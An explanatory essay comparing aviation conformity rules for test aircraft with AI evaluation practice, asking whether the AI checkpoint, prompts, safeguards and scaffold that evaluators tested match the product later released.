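# The conforming test aircraft and the evaluated AI checkpoint: was the released product the one tested?

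## Why does it matter which version was tested?

Engineers test the safety of one object and then draw a conclusion about another. An airliner's maker flies a few test aircraft, and airlines rely on those flights when they carry passengers on hundreds of aircraft built later. An AI developer evaluates a saved copy of a language model, publishes the scores, and then sells access to a product that contains that copy or a later one, along with much other software. Both conclusions depend on the assumption, easily left unstated, that the object tested and the object delivered are alike in every respect that could change the result.

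The released product can differ from the tested one without anyone having cheated. A test aircraft may carry an early version of a part because the supplier has not finished the final one. A developer may keep training a model after evaluators have tested it.

A test can be sound without showing whether its results apply to a different machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, and *Type Certification* (2023), the order that guides its staff, distinguishes collecting test data from drawing a conclusion with them. For example, if a manufacturer wants to reuse a part from a certified helicopter in a new one, the data from the earlier certification remain valid. But the new helicopter still needs its own demonstration that it meets the rules, and the old data "may or may not be adequate" for that.

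### Designs, certificates and test aircraft

The regulator's approval applies first to a design, called the type design, which is defined in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations. A type design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that determines its structural strength, the airworthiness limitations (the mandatory part of the maintenance instructions), and any other data needed to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. As the last item shows, the documents exist so that an inspector can check aircraft against them years later. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.31 Type design* also includes the methods of manufacture and assembly, because two factories can make different parts from the same drawing.

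A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. It includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. The approval therefore covers the aircraft only when it is flown within the stated limits.

Each aircraft needs its own document, separate from the one that approves the design. The US regulation *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* defines an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that an aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

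A test article is the particular aircraft, part or specimen that engineers test. It may be a complete airliner, a landing gear leg dropped onto a plate, or a panel set alight. An applicant for a certificate must list in advance the test articles it will use to produce evidence, and show that each one matches the design before the test counts.

Manufacturers do a great deal of development flying to learn how an aircraft behaves so that they can change it. Certification tests produce evidence that the design meets the rules. The FAA treats the results of research and development flights as outside the certification process, and does not begin official flight testing until it issues a document called a Type Inspection Authorization. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, a series on how companies develop airliners, describes the official testing as essentially a repeat of the same flight programme,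 this time with every parameter logged and documented. The regulator can refuse to start if the aircraft seems too immature, as the FAA publicly did with Boeing's 777-9.

Flying the programme again is useful because more is known about the aircraft the second time, even if the pilot performs the same stall, at the same weight, that a colleague performed months before. The FAA's order describes the validity of flight data from test articles that do not represent the type design as "indeterminable". Such data may be right, and an engineer may even have good reason to think that a different bracket in the tail had no effect on the stall. But nobody can make that argument without knowing that the bracket was different, which is why the FAA wants the applicant to control the configuration and record the conformity of the test article for each flight.

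### How an AI product is put together

An AI product has no single design office, and usually no single point when its design is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development as a series of stages, from initial training to monitoring and updates after release. These stages often overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

In pre-training, the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training data well. This stage consumes most of the data and a great deal of computing power, and it yields a system that continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes the behaviour. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples and on graded attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions, reasons before answering, and declines certain requests. Throughout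 both stages the developer saves checkpoints, each a copy of the weights at one point in training. Two checkpoints from the same month can share a product name and behave differently. *Scope of testing*, a page from OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, lists two tested checkpoints, one of them only "near-final", and warns that results in production may vary slightly with the final parameters and the system prompt. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's evaluations and safeguards.)

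The system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's input, is one of several things that surround the weights. Others are safeguards: classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, checks on accounts, and monitoring of use. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the others still protect if one fails. The phrase "without safeguards" is therefore ambiguous, because a model with its classifiers switched off still has the inclination to refuse that training built into its weights.

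To do more than answer questions, the model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory and lets it try again when something goes wrong. Benchmark operators often call this a harness.

The last component is the serving system, which runs the weights on hardware and has settings of its own. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report on a model called Evon, the developer advises anyone who deploys the model to log its version, the quantization (how coarsely the system rounds the weights to save memory), the template that formats a conversation, and the decoding settings that govern how the system picks each next word. The public weights are 16-bit numbers, and the developer plans an 8-bit derivative that will have nearly the same name but slightly different weights.

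The weights, system prompt, safeguards, scaffold and serving settings together make up the product's configuration. When somebody reports that "the model" passed a test, the words could refer to any of these:

- a checkpoint, which may or may not be the one the developer went on to release;
- a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, so that evaluators can measure what it is able to do;
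- the bare model, with its ordinary training but without the product's outer safeguards;
- a model inside the evaluator's own scaffold, as in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), where a British government institute examined a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in software that it had written itself;
- the full product, as a customer meets it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for different configurations under the same name, Astra. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model without system-level safeguards, but ran its tests for teenage users with the protections for under-18s in place.

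How much this matters in principle is the subject of a position paper by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

Here M is the weights, S is the scaffolding in a broad sense (prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface, tools), and C is the context of use, including who the users are and who supervises. They then imagine two medical advice systems with identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. A test of M alone gives both systems the same score, although a hospital would have good reason to prefer the second.

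The argument is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title might suggest. The medical systems are a thought experiment, which proves that weights alone do not determine behaviour but does not show how large the difference is for any real product. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluating M can identify B if S and C are fixed. They doubt that this condition holds in deployed settings, and they are probably right about current practice. The exception is still more important than it looks, because conformity in aviation more or less means holding the surroundings fixed and recording them.

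Their experiment is harder to dismiss. They collected 180 transcripts from three leading models in four scaffolds, one of which prompted the model to help users check its answers. Assessors then scored the transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. The checking scaffold raised one model to the top of the scale for helping users check answers, but had no measurable effect on another model. The study is small and covers only one property. Still, if a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it, evaluators can't test the bare model and then add a standard correction for the software around it. They have to test the combination or justify assuming that it behaves like its parts.

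### From the tested object to the user

Between a test result and the person who relies on it there are three links, and each can break while the others hold.

1. **From the tested object to the documented design.** Somebody has to be able to say what the object was, and whether it matched a written description. In aviation the applicant signs a statement of conformity for each aircraft or part that it presents for test. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a record of the checkpoint, system prompt, safeguards, scaffold and settings that the evaluators actually used.

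2. **From the documented design to the released product.** An aircraft factory builds every example afresh, and each part falls somewhere within its tolerances, so the regulator supervises production and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Here AI has a real advantage, since a computer can copy a file of weights exactly, as often as anyone likes. The advantage stops at the weights. A released product also has a system prompt, classifiers and serving settings, and the evaluators may have worked with other versions of these or with none.

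3. **From the released product to what users receive months later.** Aircraft change in service, and the rules follow them; a sufficiently extensive change to the design requires a whole new type certificate. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace the system prompt or the weights overnight, and the customer need not install anything or even notice. OpenAI acknowledges the effect on its own figures. The scores it published when it launched a model reflect the version it evaluated then, while the scores it gives for that model in a later system card, for comparison, may come from a later version.

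A test result can apply to a released product that differs from the tested one, provided somebody knows the differences and can explain why they do not affect the result. Every test aircraft differs from the aircraft that airlines fly, if only because it carries test instruments.

### Approval under a rule, and advice for a decision

The comparison is limited by what the tests are for. An aircraft maker tests to obtain an approval, and the conditions for it are written beforehand. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the design must generally meet the requirements in force on the date of the application, plus any special conditions the FAA sets for novel features. The applicant submits the type design, test reports and calculations, and certifies that it has complied. The FAA must then find that the design meets the requirements, or that other factors make up for any shortfall, and that no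 feature makes the aircraft unsafe. If the FAA makes these findings, the applicant is entitled to the certificate. Evidence from the wrong aircraft doesn't count towards this certificate, which the company needs before it can sell.

Most AI evaluations inform a decision that the developer makes for itself. In a recent case, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra against a threshold it had written in its own policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI found that the model reached the highest level of concern for cybersecurity, strengthened the protections, and released it in September 2026.

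A developer deciding whether to release a model may have good reasons to test something other than the product. OpenAI says that it runs its tests of harmful requests without the outer safeguards to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour is acceptable, which is useful to know if classifiers sometimes fail. Much AI evaluation resembles a development flight in this respect, and it would be unfair to judge it as a certification flight. The problem arises when someone quotes the result as a fact about the product. In aviation, the FAA can object that the wrong aircraft was tested, but a reader of a system card usually has to work out whether the right version was tested from only what the developer chose to disclose.

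## What must an aircraft match before a certification test counts?

The FAA's power to reject a test of the wrong aircraft rests on three short regulations and a long staff manual. Under the regulations, the applicant does most of the checking. Section 21.33 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR, *Inspection and tests*) requires the applicant to make all inspections necessary to determine that its materials match the specifications in the type design, its parts match the drawings, and its manufacturing and assembly follow the processes in the design. The applicant may not present an aircraft or part to the FAA for testing until it has shown all three. It must also determine whether the design meets the airworthiness requirements, but it doesn't have to show this beforehand, since the test should help to settle it.

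Section 21.33 also bars the applicant from changing an aircraft between showing that it conforms and presenting it for test. Otherwise, a company could replace an actuator after its inspection and give the FAA an aircraft that no longer matched the one it had inspected. The FAA can authorize exceptions at the applicant's request.

Section 21.53 in the eCFR, *Statement of conformity*, requires the applicant to sign a statement for each test article declaring that the applicant has complied with the conditions for presenting the article, including the ban on changes.

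Before flight tests, section 21.35 of the FAA's rules also requires the applicant to show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, has completed the necessary ground inspections and tests, and conforms to the type design. The applicant must provide a report on the flights it has already made, and for an airliner the company's test pilot must sign it. If the aircraft then fails to meet a requirement in a way that might make further data meaningless, the applicant must stop flying until it shows that it has corrected the problem.

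The FAA's order *Type Certification* (8110.4C), rather than these regulations, explains how the FAA should check the applicant's work. The order dates from 2005, and the FAA's online record lists the October 2023 version, which includes Change 7, as active. Change 7 updated office names and some formatting, so the procedure itself is older than 2023. The FAA's notice *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (March 2026) follows a 2023 notice that supplemented the order. Its stated purpose is to govern what airliner makers must disclose about safety-critical systems, so it does not change the conformity procedure.

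### From the drawings to the test

The aircraft must match a design that the FAA has not yet approved and that may still exist partly as sketches. In its order, the FAA prefers drawings that the applicant can readily expand into production drawings, but it accepts that inspectors may sometimes have to work from engineering layouts or sketches. Before approval, the applicant must then show that the production drawings incorporate the sketches, or inspectors may have to check the first production article against both.

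Four forms carry most of the procedure.

| Form | Who completes it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 8130-9, Statement of Conformity | Applicant | Declares that the test article matches the proposed design |
| 8120-10, Request for Conformity | FAA engineer | Asks a manufacturing inspector to check an article or test set-up |
| 8100-1, the inspection record | FAA manufacturing inspector | Records the findings, including every non-conformity and what became of it |
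| 8110-1, Type Inspection Authorization | FAA engineering office | Authorizes the official inspections, ground tests and flight tests |

When a supplier makes a landing gear leg for a drop test, the applicant inspects 100 percent of it, as the order specifies, and somebody in a responsible position then signs Form 8130-9. If the leg is still at the supplier's factory, the applicant can send a representative there to inspect it and sign, or appoint an agent at the supplier in writing. The FAA's inspector normally waits for this form before starting, except for work that later assembly will hide, which the inspector has to see before it is covered.

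An FAA engineer requests the government's inspection on Form 8120-10, adding special instructions if a feature of the leg is particularly important to the test. The inspector will not begin without this form. The inspector records the findings on Form 8100-1, and an engineer or FAA-authorized representative must decide what to do about each non-conformity. For parts that pass through another FAA office's area, the inspector also attaches a tag giving the part number, the serial number and the drawing change used for the inspection, so that anyone who later handles the leg can tell which version of the drawing it matched.

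The test set-up must conform as well as the leg, because a faulty load sensor on the drop rig would make the result unusable even if the leg were perfect. The applicant's test plan must describe the items under test, the equipment and how the applicant will calibrate it, and a step-by-step procedure with defined pass and fail criteria. Once an engineer has approved the plan, the inspector checks both the leg and the set-up. An authorized witness then watches at least the critical parts of the test and signs a record that the applicant followed the plan.

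Inspectors also keep track of the article after the test. Under the order, a structural part that has carried more than its limit load (the greatest load expected in service) should be clearly and permanently marked so that it never ends up in an aircraft for sale. For an engine endurance test, inspectors record the dimensions of parts subject to wear beforehand and compare them afterwards. The applicant should not clean or dismantle the engine until the inspector is there, because doing so could remove evidence such as a leak or a stuck valve.

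Conformity does not establish that the landing gear is well designed, since a part can match a bad drawing exactly. The order assigns that question to a separate engineering compliance inspection, which checks, for example, that fuel lines run far enough from anything that could ignite the fuel. The aircraft must conform to the design before that inspection as well. Manufacturing inspectors who notice a questionable clearance or a drain in the wrong place should still raise it with the engineers.

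### How inspectors choose what to verify

The FAA does not repeat the applicant's whole inspection, so someone has to choose what it checks. The FAA says heavy workloads limit its staff to a small fraction of the activities in a certification project, and the order advises against having inspectors personally do a complete inspection of every part they record.

Engineers identify the features and components critical to the test result and ask inspectors to check them. The FAA's manufacturing side adds whatever it will need later to approve production. The two offices then agree on a joint conformity plan. Applicants usually draft the plan, but the FAA makes the final decision on it.

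How closely inspectors check a prototype depends largely on the company. With an inexperienced applicant, they verify several inspections until they are confident they can rely on its staff, then gradually reduce their involvement. A company whose quality system the FAA has accepted before gets less scrutiny, provided that it puts its prototypes through that system. A company that inspects prototypes through a separate channel must explain how that channel ensures conformity and how the company documents the prototype's configuration as the design changes. A new material or manufacturing method also needs closer scrutiny, because the industry may not yet have a settled way of controlling its quality.

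The inspector may check a sample of a trusted applicant's products and records rather than all of them. The sampling procedure should follow a nationally recognized standard with a confidence level of at least 90 percent, and the FAA should keep a complete description of the procedure in its files.

That figure means less by itself than it seems to. Suppose that a share p of a large set of inspection records is wrong, and that an inspector draws n of them at random. The chance that every record in the sample is right is

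(1 − p)ⁿ

With 22 records and p at 10 percent, the chance is just under one in ten. So an inspector who checks 22 records and finds no errors can claim, with 90 percent confidence, that fewer than a tenth of the whole set are wrong. At the same confidence level, lowering the bound to 5 percent takes 45 records without an error, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 230. The order's instruction on sampling sets the confidence level but not the tolerable share of errors, which has to come from the standard the inspector picks.

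Random sampling also treats a wrong record for a cabin trim panel the same as one for the elevator hinge, so the plan has to name critical characteristics separately.

A part can match its drawing and still not be typical of production. Every dimension has a tolerance, and a part made at the thick end of its tolerance conforms but may be stronger than most of the parts that follow. The order raises this problem for parts that already have FAA approval. These normally don't need a new inspection, and a check of the installation may be enough, but an engineer who worries that a feature lies towards one end of its tolerance can still ask the inspector to look into that feature's history. The procedure has no closer check on whether a conforming test article is also a typical one.

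The order's questions for inspectors also concern later production. Inspectors check whether the applicant can trace the raw material to the finished prototype part, whether the tolerances on the drawing are attainable in production, and whether production workers could duplicate the workmanship. A prototype that a master machinist has fitted by hand may match its drawings and still be impossible for the factory to reproduce. For special processes such as heat treatment or welding, the written specification has to be precise enough for someone else to follow, and inspectors should reject words that are open to interpretation. The order's examples include "adequate", "as necessary" and "room temperature".

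### A flight-control program, from source code to checksum

The FAA's order gives inspectors a separate checklist for software because they can't measure it with a gauge. Suppose an applicant wants to fly a test aircraft whose flight-control computer should contain version 4.2 of a program. Programmers wrote the program as source code, which people can read. A compiler translated that into object code, the numbers that the computer executes, and a technician loaded the object code into the aircraft. The engineers reviewed the source code, but the object code moves the control surfaces, so the inspector has to trace the loaded object code back to the reviewed source code.

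The inspector first checks the software version. If it is version 4.2, for example, a version description document lists what makes up that version. The inspector compares this document with the engineering drawings, source code, object code, test procedures and loaded hardware, down to the revision level of each. If the drawing specifies 4.2 but the computer holds 4.1, the aircraft does not conform, even if it flies well with 4.1.

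The company must also have records of how the program reached its present state. It must have dealt properly with every software problem report, though known faults may remain. All the software and procedures must be under configuration control, so that nobody can alter them without leaving a record. This includes support software such as compilers, because a different compiler version or setting can turn the same source code into different object code. The company must also have successfully run the verification and acceptance tests, following approved procedures, and recorded them.

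Then the inspector looks for records showing that the company compiled the object code from the released source code by approved procedures. The released source code is the copy the company has formally issued, not a nearly identical copy on a programmer's machine that includes a later correction. Records must also show that the company completed its technical acceptance of the software before anyone loaded it.

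The technician then loads the released object code onto the aircraft by the released procedure, and somebody verifies the load, for example with a checksum, which is a short number calculated from a file. The simplest kind adds up all the bytes and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. Three bytes with the values 18, 52 and 86 give 156. If loading corrupts the 52 into a 53, the result is 157, and the mismatch reveals the error. Simple addition misses some errors, since the same three bytes in the wrong order still give 156. A cyclic redundancy check, another of the order's examples, catches many errors of this kind because it uses a form of division that depends on the order of the bits.

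Last, the program must complete its start-up procedure, and the inspector checks for any sign that the company departed from its own procedures.

The checksum gives strong evidence only that the file in the aircraft is the same as the file the company released. If an engineer had compiled the wrong source code and released the result as 4.2, the checksum would still match. The compilation record has to rule out that error, and it is only as reliable as the company's record-keeping. Similarly, showing that two copies of an AI model's weights are identical doesn't establish which training run produced them or whether evaluators tested them.

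### Three inspections on the ground

The Type Inspection Authorization, Form 8110-1, applies the procedure to the whole aircraft. FAA engineers issue it after examining the applicant's test results and finding them acceptable. It should refer to the aircraft's final configuration for the flight tests. They can issue it in stages, so that basic airworthiness is established before anyone tries the more dangerous manoeuvres. The FAA's order lets small projects combine or skip many steps, but a project that needs an official flight test can't skip the authorization.

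The ground inspection that goes with it normally has three phases.

The preliminary inspection runs while the applicant develops and builds the prototype. Inspectors look at components and systems as they become ready. The applicant should promptly report any change to something an inspector has already cleared, and the inspector may want to witness a re-inspection. This can become absurd if the prototype changes every week, so the order allows inspectors to stop keeping up with the changes and go on to the next phase if practicable.

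The official inspection covers the complete aircraft just before the FAA flies it. By submitting Form 8130-9, the applicant vouches that the aircraft is ready. The inspector watches the operation of the systems that can run on the ground, observes the weighing of the aircraft, and checks that the scales are accurate. Only the applicant's people operate the systems, and FAA staff may not do any mechanical work. After the inspection, the applicant should not work on the aircraft unless the inspector agrees. This applies to repairs that restore the aircraft to its drawings as well as to changes that depart from them.

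The coordinated ground-flight inspection continues through the flight programme. The regulation bans changes only until the applicant presents the aircraft for test, but mechanics still move ballast, replace instruments and make repairs after that. Under the order, the inspector and the flight test staff should therefore agree on a system for reporting daily changes. The inspector checks that the ballast is accurately weighed, correctly placed and secure, and that the instruments are properly installed, while an outside agency vouches for their calibration. The FAA's pilot should not take off before coordinating with the inspector or project manager. One clearance can cover several flights if the inspector has reviewed all the planned configurations, made any necessary inspections and told the pilot.

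An applicant needs a procedure for telling inspectors about engineering changes throughout the project. If a change affects an item that an inspector has already passed, the inspector checks the changed item and records the result, even if the applicant thinks the change is trivial.

### Is the FAA's check redundant?

US manufacturers have argued for years that they pay for the same inspection twice. Two trade groups, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), made this case in *Conformity Inspections for Type Certification Programs*, a proposal to a 2017 review of aviation rules. Their argument starts from the regulations. Sections 21.33 and 21.53 make the applicant responsible for conformity but do not require the FAA to verify it again. That requirement comes from the order.

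The trade groups are right about the text of the regulations. Section 21.33 requires the applicant to allow any inspection the FAA considers necessary, but it does not require the FAA to inspect. The FAA's order adds the requirement for a successful FAA conformity inspection before any certification test on the ground or in the air. The FAA could therefore drop this second check without changing the regulations, as the trade groups asked.

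GAMA and AIA take their cost figures from a committee of industry and FAA representatives that reported in June 2013 on the rules for small aeroplanes. Its working group agreed unanimously that the FAA's conformity process was the largest driver of certification costs. According to GAMA and AIA, replacing that process would save each applicant the work of two to eight full-time staff, depending on the project. It would also save $40,000 a year in travel costs in routine times and up to $200,000 a month at the peak of a certification programme. Delay costs the most, at over $100,000 a day for a small aeroplane.

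These estimates come from people who wanted the process changed, although FAA representatives also sat on the committee. They concern small aeroplanes, so they can't simply be scaled up to an airliner. The total also depends heavily on how many days the check delays a programme. The proposal gives a cost per day but not the number of days, and refers readers to the 2013 report for the detailed analysis. The order's time limits allow a rough estimate. When a request for inspection has to go through the FAA's manufacturing office, the order allows two business days for it to get there and four more for it to reach the authorized inspection representative. If an entire programme stood still for those six days, the loss at the trade groups' rate would exceed $600,000. The loss would presumably be smaller for a company that had planned its inspections properly, because it would have other work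 to do in the meantime.

In place of the second check, GAMA and AIA want the FAA to accept a company's configuration management system, a controlled record of which version of every part is in which test aircraft. Such a system can link the test plan directly to the aircraft's configuration and the test schedule. Under the existing process, different tests on the same article often require separate requests, which staff coordinate by hand or in spreadsheets. The trade groups also claim that only the United States requires the second check, and that the European and Canadian regulators allow a manufacturer to use a configuration management system they have approved or accepted. By their account, those regulators still examine the system that keeps the records, while the FAA also examines parts.

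The FAA's order gives several reasons for inspecting parts. The inspection verifies that the applicant's own inspection was accurate and complete. It objectively documents that the test article and set-up match the design data. It also serves production, because the inspector and the engineer have to determine whether the company can build the product consistently.

A second inspection can fairly be called "redundant", but that redundancy is how it catches the first inspector's mistakes. Physical inspections and configuration databases are also good at catching different errors. If a mechanic fits the old bracket but records the new one, the database will show a conforming aircraft, and only someone who looks at the bracket will find the error. If one drawing among thousands is a revision behind, a database will probably find it sooner than an inspector checking a sample. The most useful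 evidence would be a count of how often FAA inspectors find a non-conformity that the applicant missed and that could have changed a test result. Neither the trade groups' proposal nor the FAA's stated reasons include such a count. Without one, it is hard to say whether the check is worth its cost, though the case for dropping it looks weaker than the case for using it more selectively.

The order already does this partly. Besides sampling, it has a streamlined process for applicants who plan early. The applicant's own engineering representative, if the FAA has authorized one, can issue the request, and an authorized inspection representative can carry out the check without prior review by the FAA's engineers. This is faster, but it makes the second check less independent of the first.

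The proposal went to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which advises the FAA. The committee was conducting a review because an executive order had told agencies to look for regulations to repeal, replace or modify (ARAC, 2017). It accepted its report on 14 September 2017 and submitted it on 25 September. The FAA's page for the report now gives its status as "Closed", which could mean that the proposal was adopted or refused. However, the October 2023 version of the FAA's order still requires a successful FAA conformity inspection before any certification test. In a later list of reforms, which links to the government's October 2024 rulemaking agenda, GAMA was still asking for the "redundant" requirement to be removed.

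## What happens when the test aircraft differs from the final design?

Engineers never test an exact copy of the final design, so a regulator has to decide which differences matter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) handles this more openly than the FAA does. *21.A.11 Scope*, a chapter of the European rules on type certificates, contains EASA's rule on inspections and tests, point 21.A.33, along with official guidance. Before each test, the applicant must verify that the specimen's materials, parts and assembly "adequately conform" to the proposed type design. The applicant must then issue a statement of conformity that lists any potential non-conformity and explains why it will not affect the test results. EASA may inspect the specimen to check the statement.

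The FAA's order rejects words such as "adequate" in manufacturing specifications, but EASA defines the term. A specimen is adequate if its non-conformities do not compromise the purpose or results of the test. EASA considers a test compromised, for example, if the specimen performs better than the proposed design or masks a way the design could fail.

By this definition, a specimen can be adequate for one test and inadequate for another. An aircraft with water tanks in place of passengers and an otherwise empty cabin may be suitable for measuring stall speed, as long as its weight and balance are right, but it would not be suitable for timing an evacuation.

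EASA's guidance describes two kinds of non-conformity. Engineers may deliberately design the test specimen differently from the aircraft, for example by adding heavy steel fittings where a wing bolts to a strength-test rig. They know about such differences months ahead and should address them in the test plan. The workshop may also depart from the specimen's drawings, for instance by drilling a hole slightly out of place. Such errors can't be planned for and have to be found by inspection. The applicant does not have to classify its non-conformities this way, provided that it explicitly addresses and justifies each one.

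The UK kept this guidance after leaving the European Union, and the CAA's *AMC 21.A.33 Inspections and tests* is almost identical.

### Differences that make a test harder or easier

EASA accepts that an applicant may choose a specimen that conservatively covers several designs, including future ones. For example, a manufacturer planning three versions of a cargo door that share a hinge can test the hinge with the heaviest door. If the hinge holds, the manufacturer can argue that it will also hold the lighter doors. If it breaks, it might still hold a lighter door, but the manufacturer may have to test that combination separately.

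A difference that is conservative in one respect may not be in another. A test door that is 10 percent heavier than the final one, but no stiffer, has a natural frequency about 5 percent lower. It loads the hinge more, but a vibration test with it might not show a resonance that the lighter door would have with the engines. A claim that a difference is conservative therefore has to specify the test and the kind of failure.

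When the difference favours the specimen, the applicant has to work out how much it helped. Suppose a panel must carry 100 kilonewtons. The drawing calls for a thickness of 4.0 millimetres, but the test panel measures 4.1, which is outside its tolerance, and it fails at 106 kilonewtons. If the panel tore in tension, its strength is roughly proportional to its thickness, so a panel of the right thickness would have carried about

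106 × (4.0 / 4.1) ≈ 103.4 kilonewtons

That is enough. But if the panel buckled under compression, its strength depends roughly on the cube of its thickness:

106 × (4.0 / 4.1)³ ≈ 98.4 kilonewtons

The applicant could justify the extra tenth of a millimetre in the first calculation but not in the second. A careful engineer would also calculate the strength of the thinnest panel that the drawing allows, which would leave even less margin. Knowing how the panel fails and how far the result was from the limit matters more here than the size of the difference. EASA expects applicants to report significantly reduced margins and unusual interpretations of test results.

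### Who accepts a difference

In the United States, the applicant has to resolve every discrepancy that inspectors record. It can correct the part, change the design, or put the part through material review, its procedure for deciding what to do with parts that don't match their drawings. The applicant may then decide to repair the part or use it as it is. Under the FAA's order, inspectors should check that the applicant has sent such decisions to FAA engineers and recorded them in the design data as one-time exceptions.

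The FAA's project manager evaluates how each non-conformity affects safety and the validity of the test. A non-conformity can be acceptable on one count but not the other. A bracket that is stronger than the drawing specifies may make a test flight safer but invalidate a strength measurement. A worn tyre may be dangerous on landing without affecting a measurement made at cruising altitude.

If an FAA inspector finds a discrepancy, they can ask the applicant to inspect the whole part again. This is sensible, because if the applicant's own inspectors missed one mistake, they may have missed others.

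Europe relies more on the company. The applicant must prepare a statement of conformity for every certification test, but EASA does not examine them all. It estimates how likely the applicant is to have overlooked a failure to meet the rules, based on the company's record and whether the item is novel or complex. It then uses this likelihood and the potential consequences to assign the item to one of four risk classes. In the lowest class, EASA takes no part in verifying the company's data or activities, although it may sample the files later as part of its general supervision. A familiar, simple item from a company with a strong record normally falls into this class even if a failure to comply could be critical. The company's own staff may then be the only people who read the justification for a non-conformity before approval.

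The European rule on late changes is also narrower than the US ban. For tests that EASA attends, it bars only changes that affect the validity of the statement of conformity. An applicant who needs to make such a change can update the statement before the test.

### The instruments have to conform too

EASA's statement of conformity also covers the test and measuring equipment. The test plan has to define the tools and electronics that run the test, and the type, characteristics, position and orientation of each sensor. In some cases it must also define how the engineers record and process the data.

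The effect of a sensor's direction is easy to underestimate. A strain gauge is a small foil strip that engineers glue to a structure to measure how far it stretches. If a technician glues the gauge to an aluminium bar ten degrees off the direction of pull, it reads about 4 percent low, and the bar seems to have more strength in reserve than it does. A filter that removes electrical noise may cause a similar error by flattening a short peak in the load.

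As with the specimen, the applicant must assess any non-conformity in the equipment and justify why it will not compromise the test. The FAA warns that a sensor may be within its calibration period when the inspector checks it but out of date by the time a delayed test begins, in which case the applicant may need to recalibrate it.

A specimen's history can matter as much as its dimensions. A landing gear leg that has been through fifty drop tests may match its drawing but contain small cracks. If earlier tests could have affected the specimen, EASA wants the applicant to account for them in the statement of conformity, with further inspections or analysis if necessary.

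### When the design changes after the test

EASA defines the "proposed type design" as the design at the time of the test. A specimen can therefore conform fully when tested and still differ from the aircraft that airlines later receive.

If the type design changes after a test, EASA says the applicant should compare the final version with the one that applied at the time of the test, and analyse any differences to make sure that the result still represents the final configuration. If it doesn't, the applicant may have to repeat the test.

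Checking design changes against completed tests is simple for one change but laborious for hundreds. Suppose a supplier replaces an actuator in the aileron, a control surface on the wing, with one that weighs two kilograms more. The extra mass could affect flutter, a dangerous vibration in which the air feeds energy into the wing, so engineers have to re-examine the flutter tests. They can immediately rule out any effect on the seat fire tests. But a programme with 200 late changes and 300 completed tests has 60,000 pairs of changes and tests. Most need no thought, but someone has to know that they exist. Small changes can also add up, as when twenty negligible additions of mass together move the aircraft's centre of gravity. EASA therefore recommends a thorough system for tracking the design as it evolves.

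Changes made because of test results must also go into the final design. If a rib cracks in a structural test and the company strengthens it, the final design and production drawings must include the stronger rib. According to the FAA's order, this is the only way inspectors can be certain that later aircraft conform to the tested articles. If the company wants to certify a prototype as an individual aircraft, the order also requires it to make every change to that prototype that the test programme showed to be necessary. If it leaves this work until the end, it may have to take much of the aircraft apart.

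EASA counts some hours flown on aircraft that differ slightly from the final design. If an aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used, it must fly at least 300 hours before certification, with the aim of showing that it is reliable and works properly. Hours flown with engines and associated systems "not significantly different" from the final standard may count, but at least 150 of the 300 must be flown on a dedicated aircraft in production configuration.

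Mitsubishi had to build a new test aircraft after it changed the design of its SpaceJet, a Japanese regional airliner, because a list of differences was not enough. The first test aircraft flew in November 2015, when the project was still called the Mitsubishi Regional Jet. In January 2017 Mitsubishi announced that it would rearrange some of the electronic systems and wiring to meet certification requirements. The new aircraft with the revised design first flew in March 2020, and the company described it as the first in the final, certifiable configuration.

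Some aerodynamic data from the older aircraft could plausibly carry over, because moving an electronics rack does little to the airflow over a wing. But flights with the old wiring did not test the new wiring, however the data were analysed. Mitsubishi cancelled the programme in February 2023 without a type certificate, so nobody will know how much of the earlier flying the regulators would have accepted.

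### When earlier data can be kept

Companies often do their development flying long before the official programme, so they have a strong reason to reuse the data. Under the FAA's order, data from flights made before the agency's conformity inspection may still be valid if the aircraft was "essentially identical" to the article that later conformed to the type design, and if the company made no significant changes between the flight and the inspection.

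EASA says a company should classify each planned test by purpose beforehand, as either a development test or a certification test. A development test doesn't have to meet the requirements of point 21.A.33, but if it did meet them, the company may later declare it a certification test with EASA's agreement. Someone must therefore have verified the specimen and equipment before the test, when the company may not have planned to use the result for certification. So EASA advises companies to control the configuration of development tests and to tell the agency if they intend to reuse a whole series for certification.

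The FAA's conditions look looser because the order does not define "essentially" or "significant". The difference is probably smaller in practice, since a company can't meet either condition without records of the earlier aircraft.

Classifying tests in advance also makes it harder for a company to pick the results it likes. If a marginal design passes a test 30 percent of the time, a company that runs the test five times has an 83 percent chance of at least one pass. Without advance classification, it could then call the passing run the certification test and the others development tests. EASA doesn't give this risk as its reason for asking companies to classify tests beforehand, but its power to refuse a later reclassification offers some protection against it.

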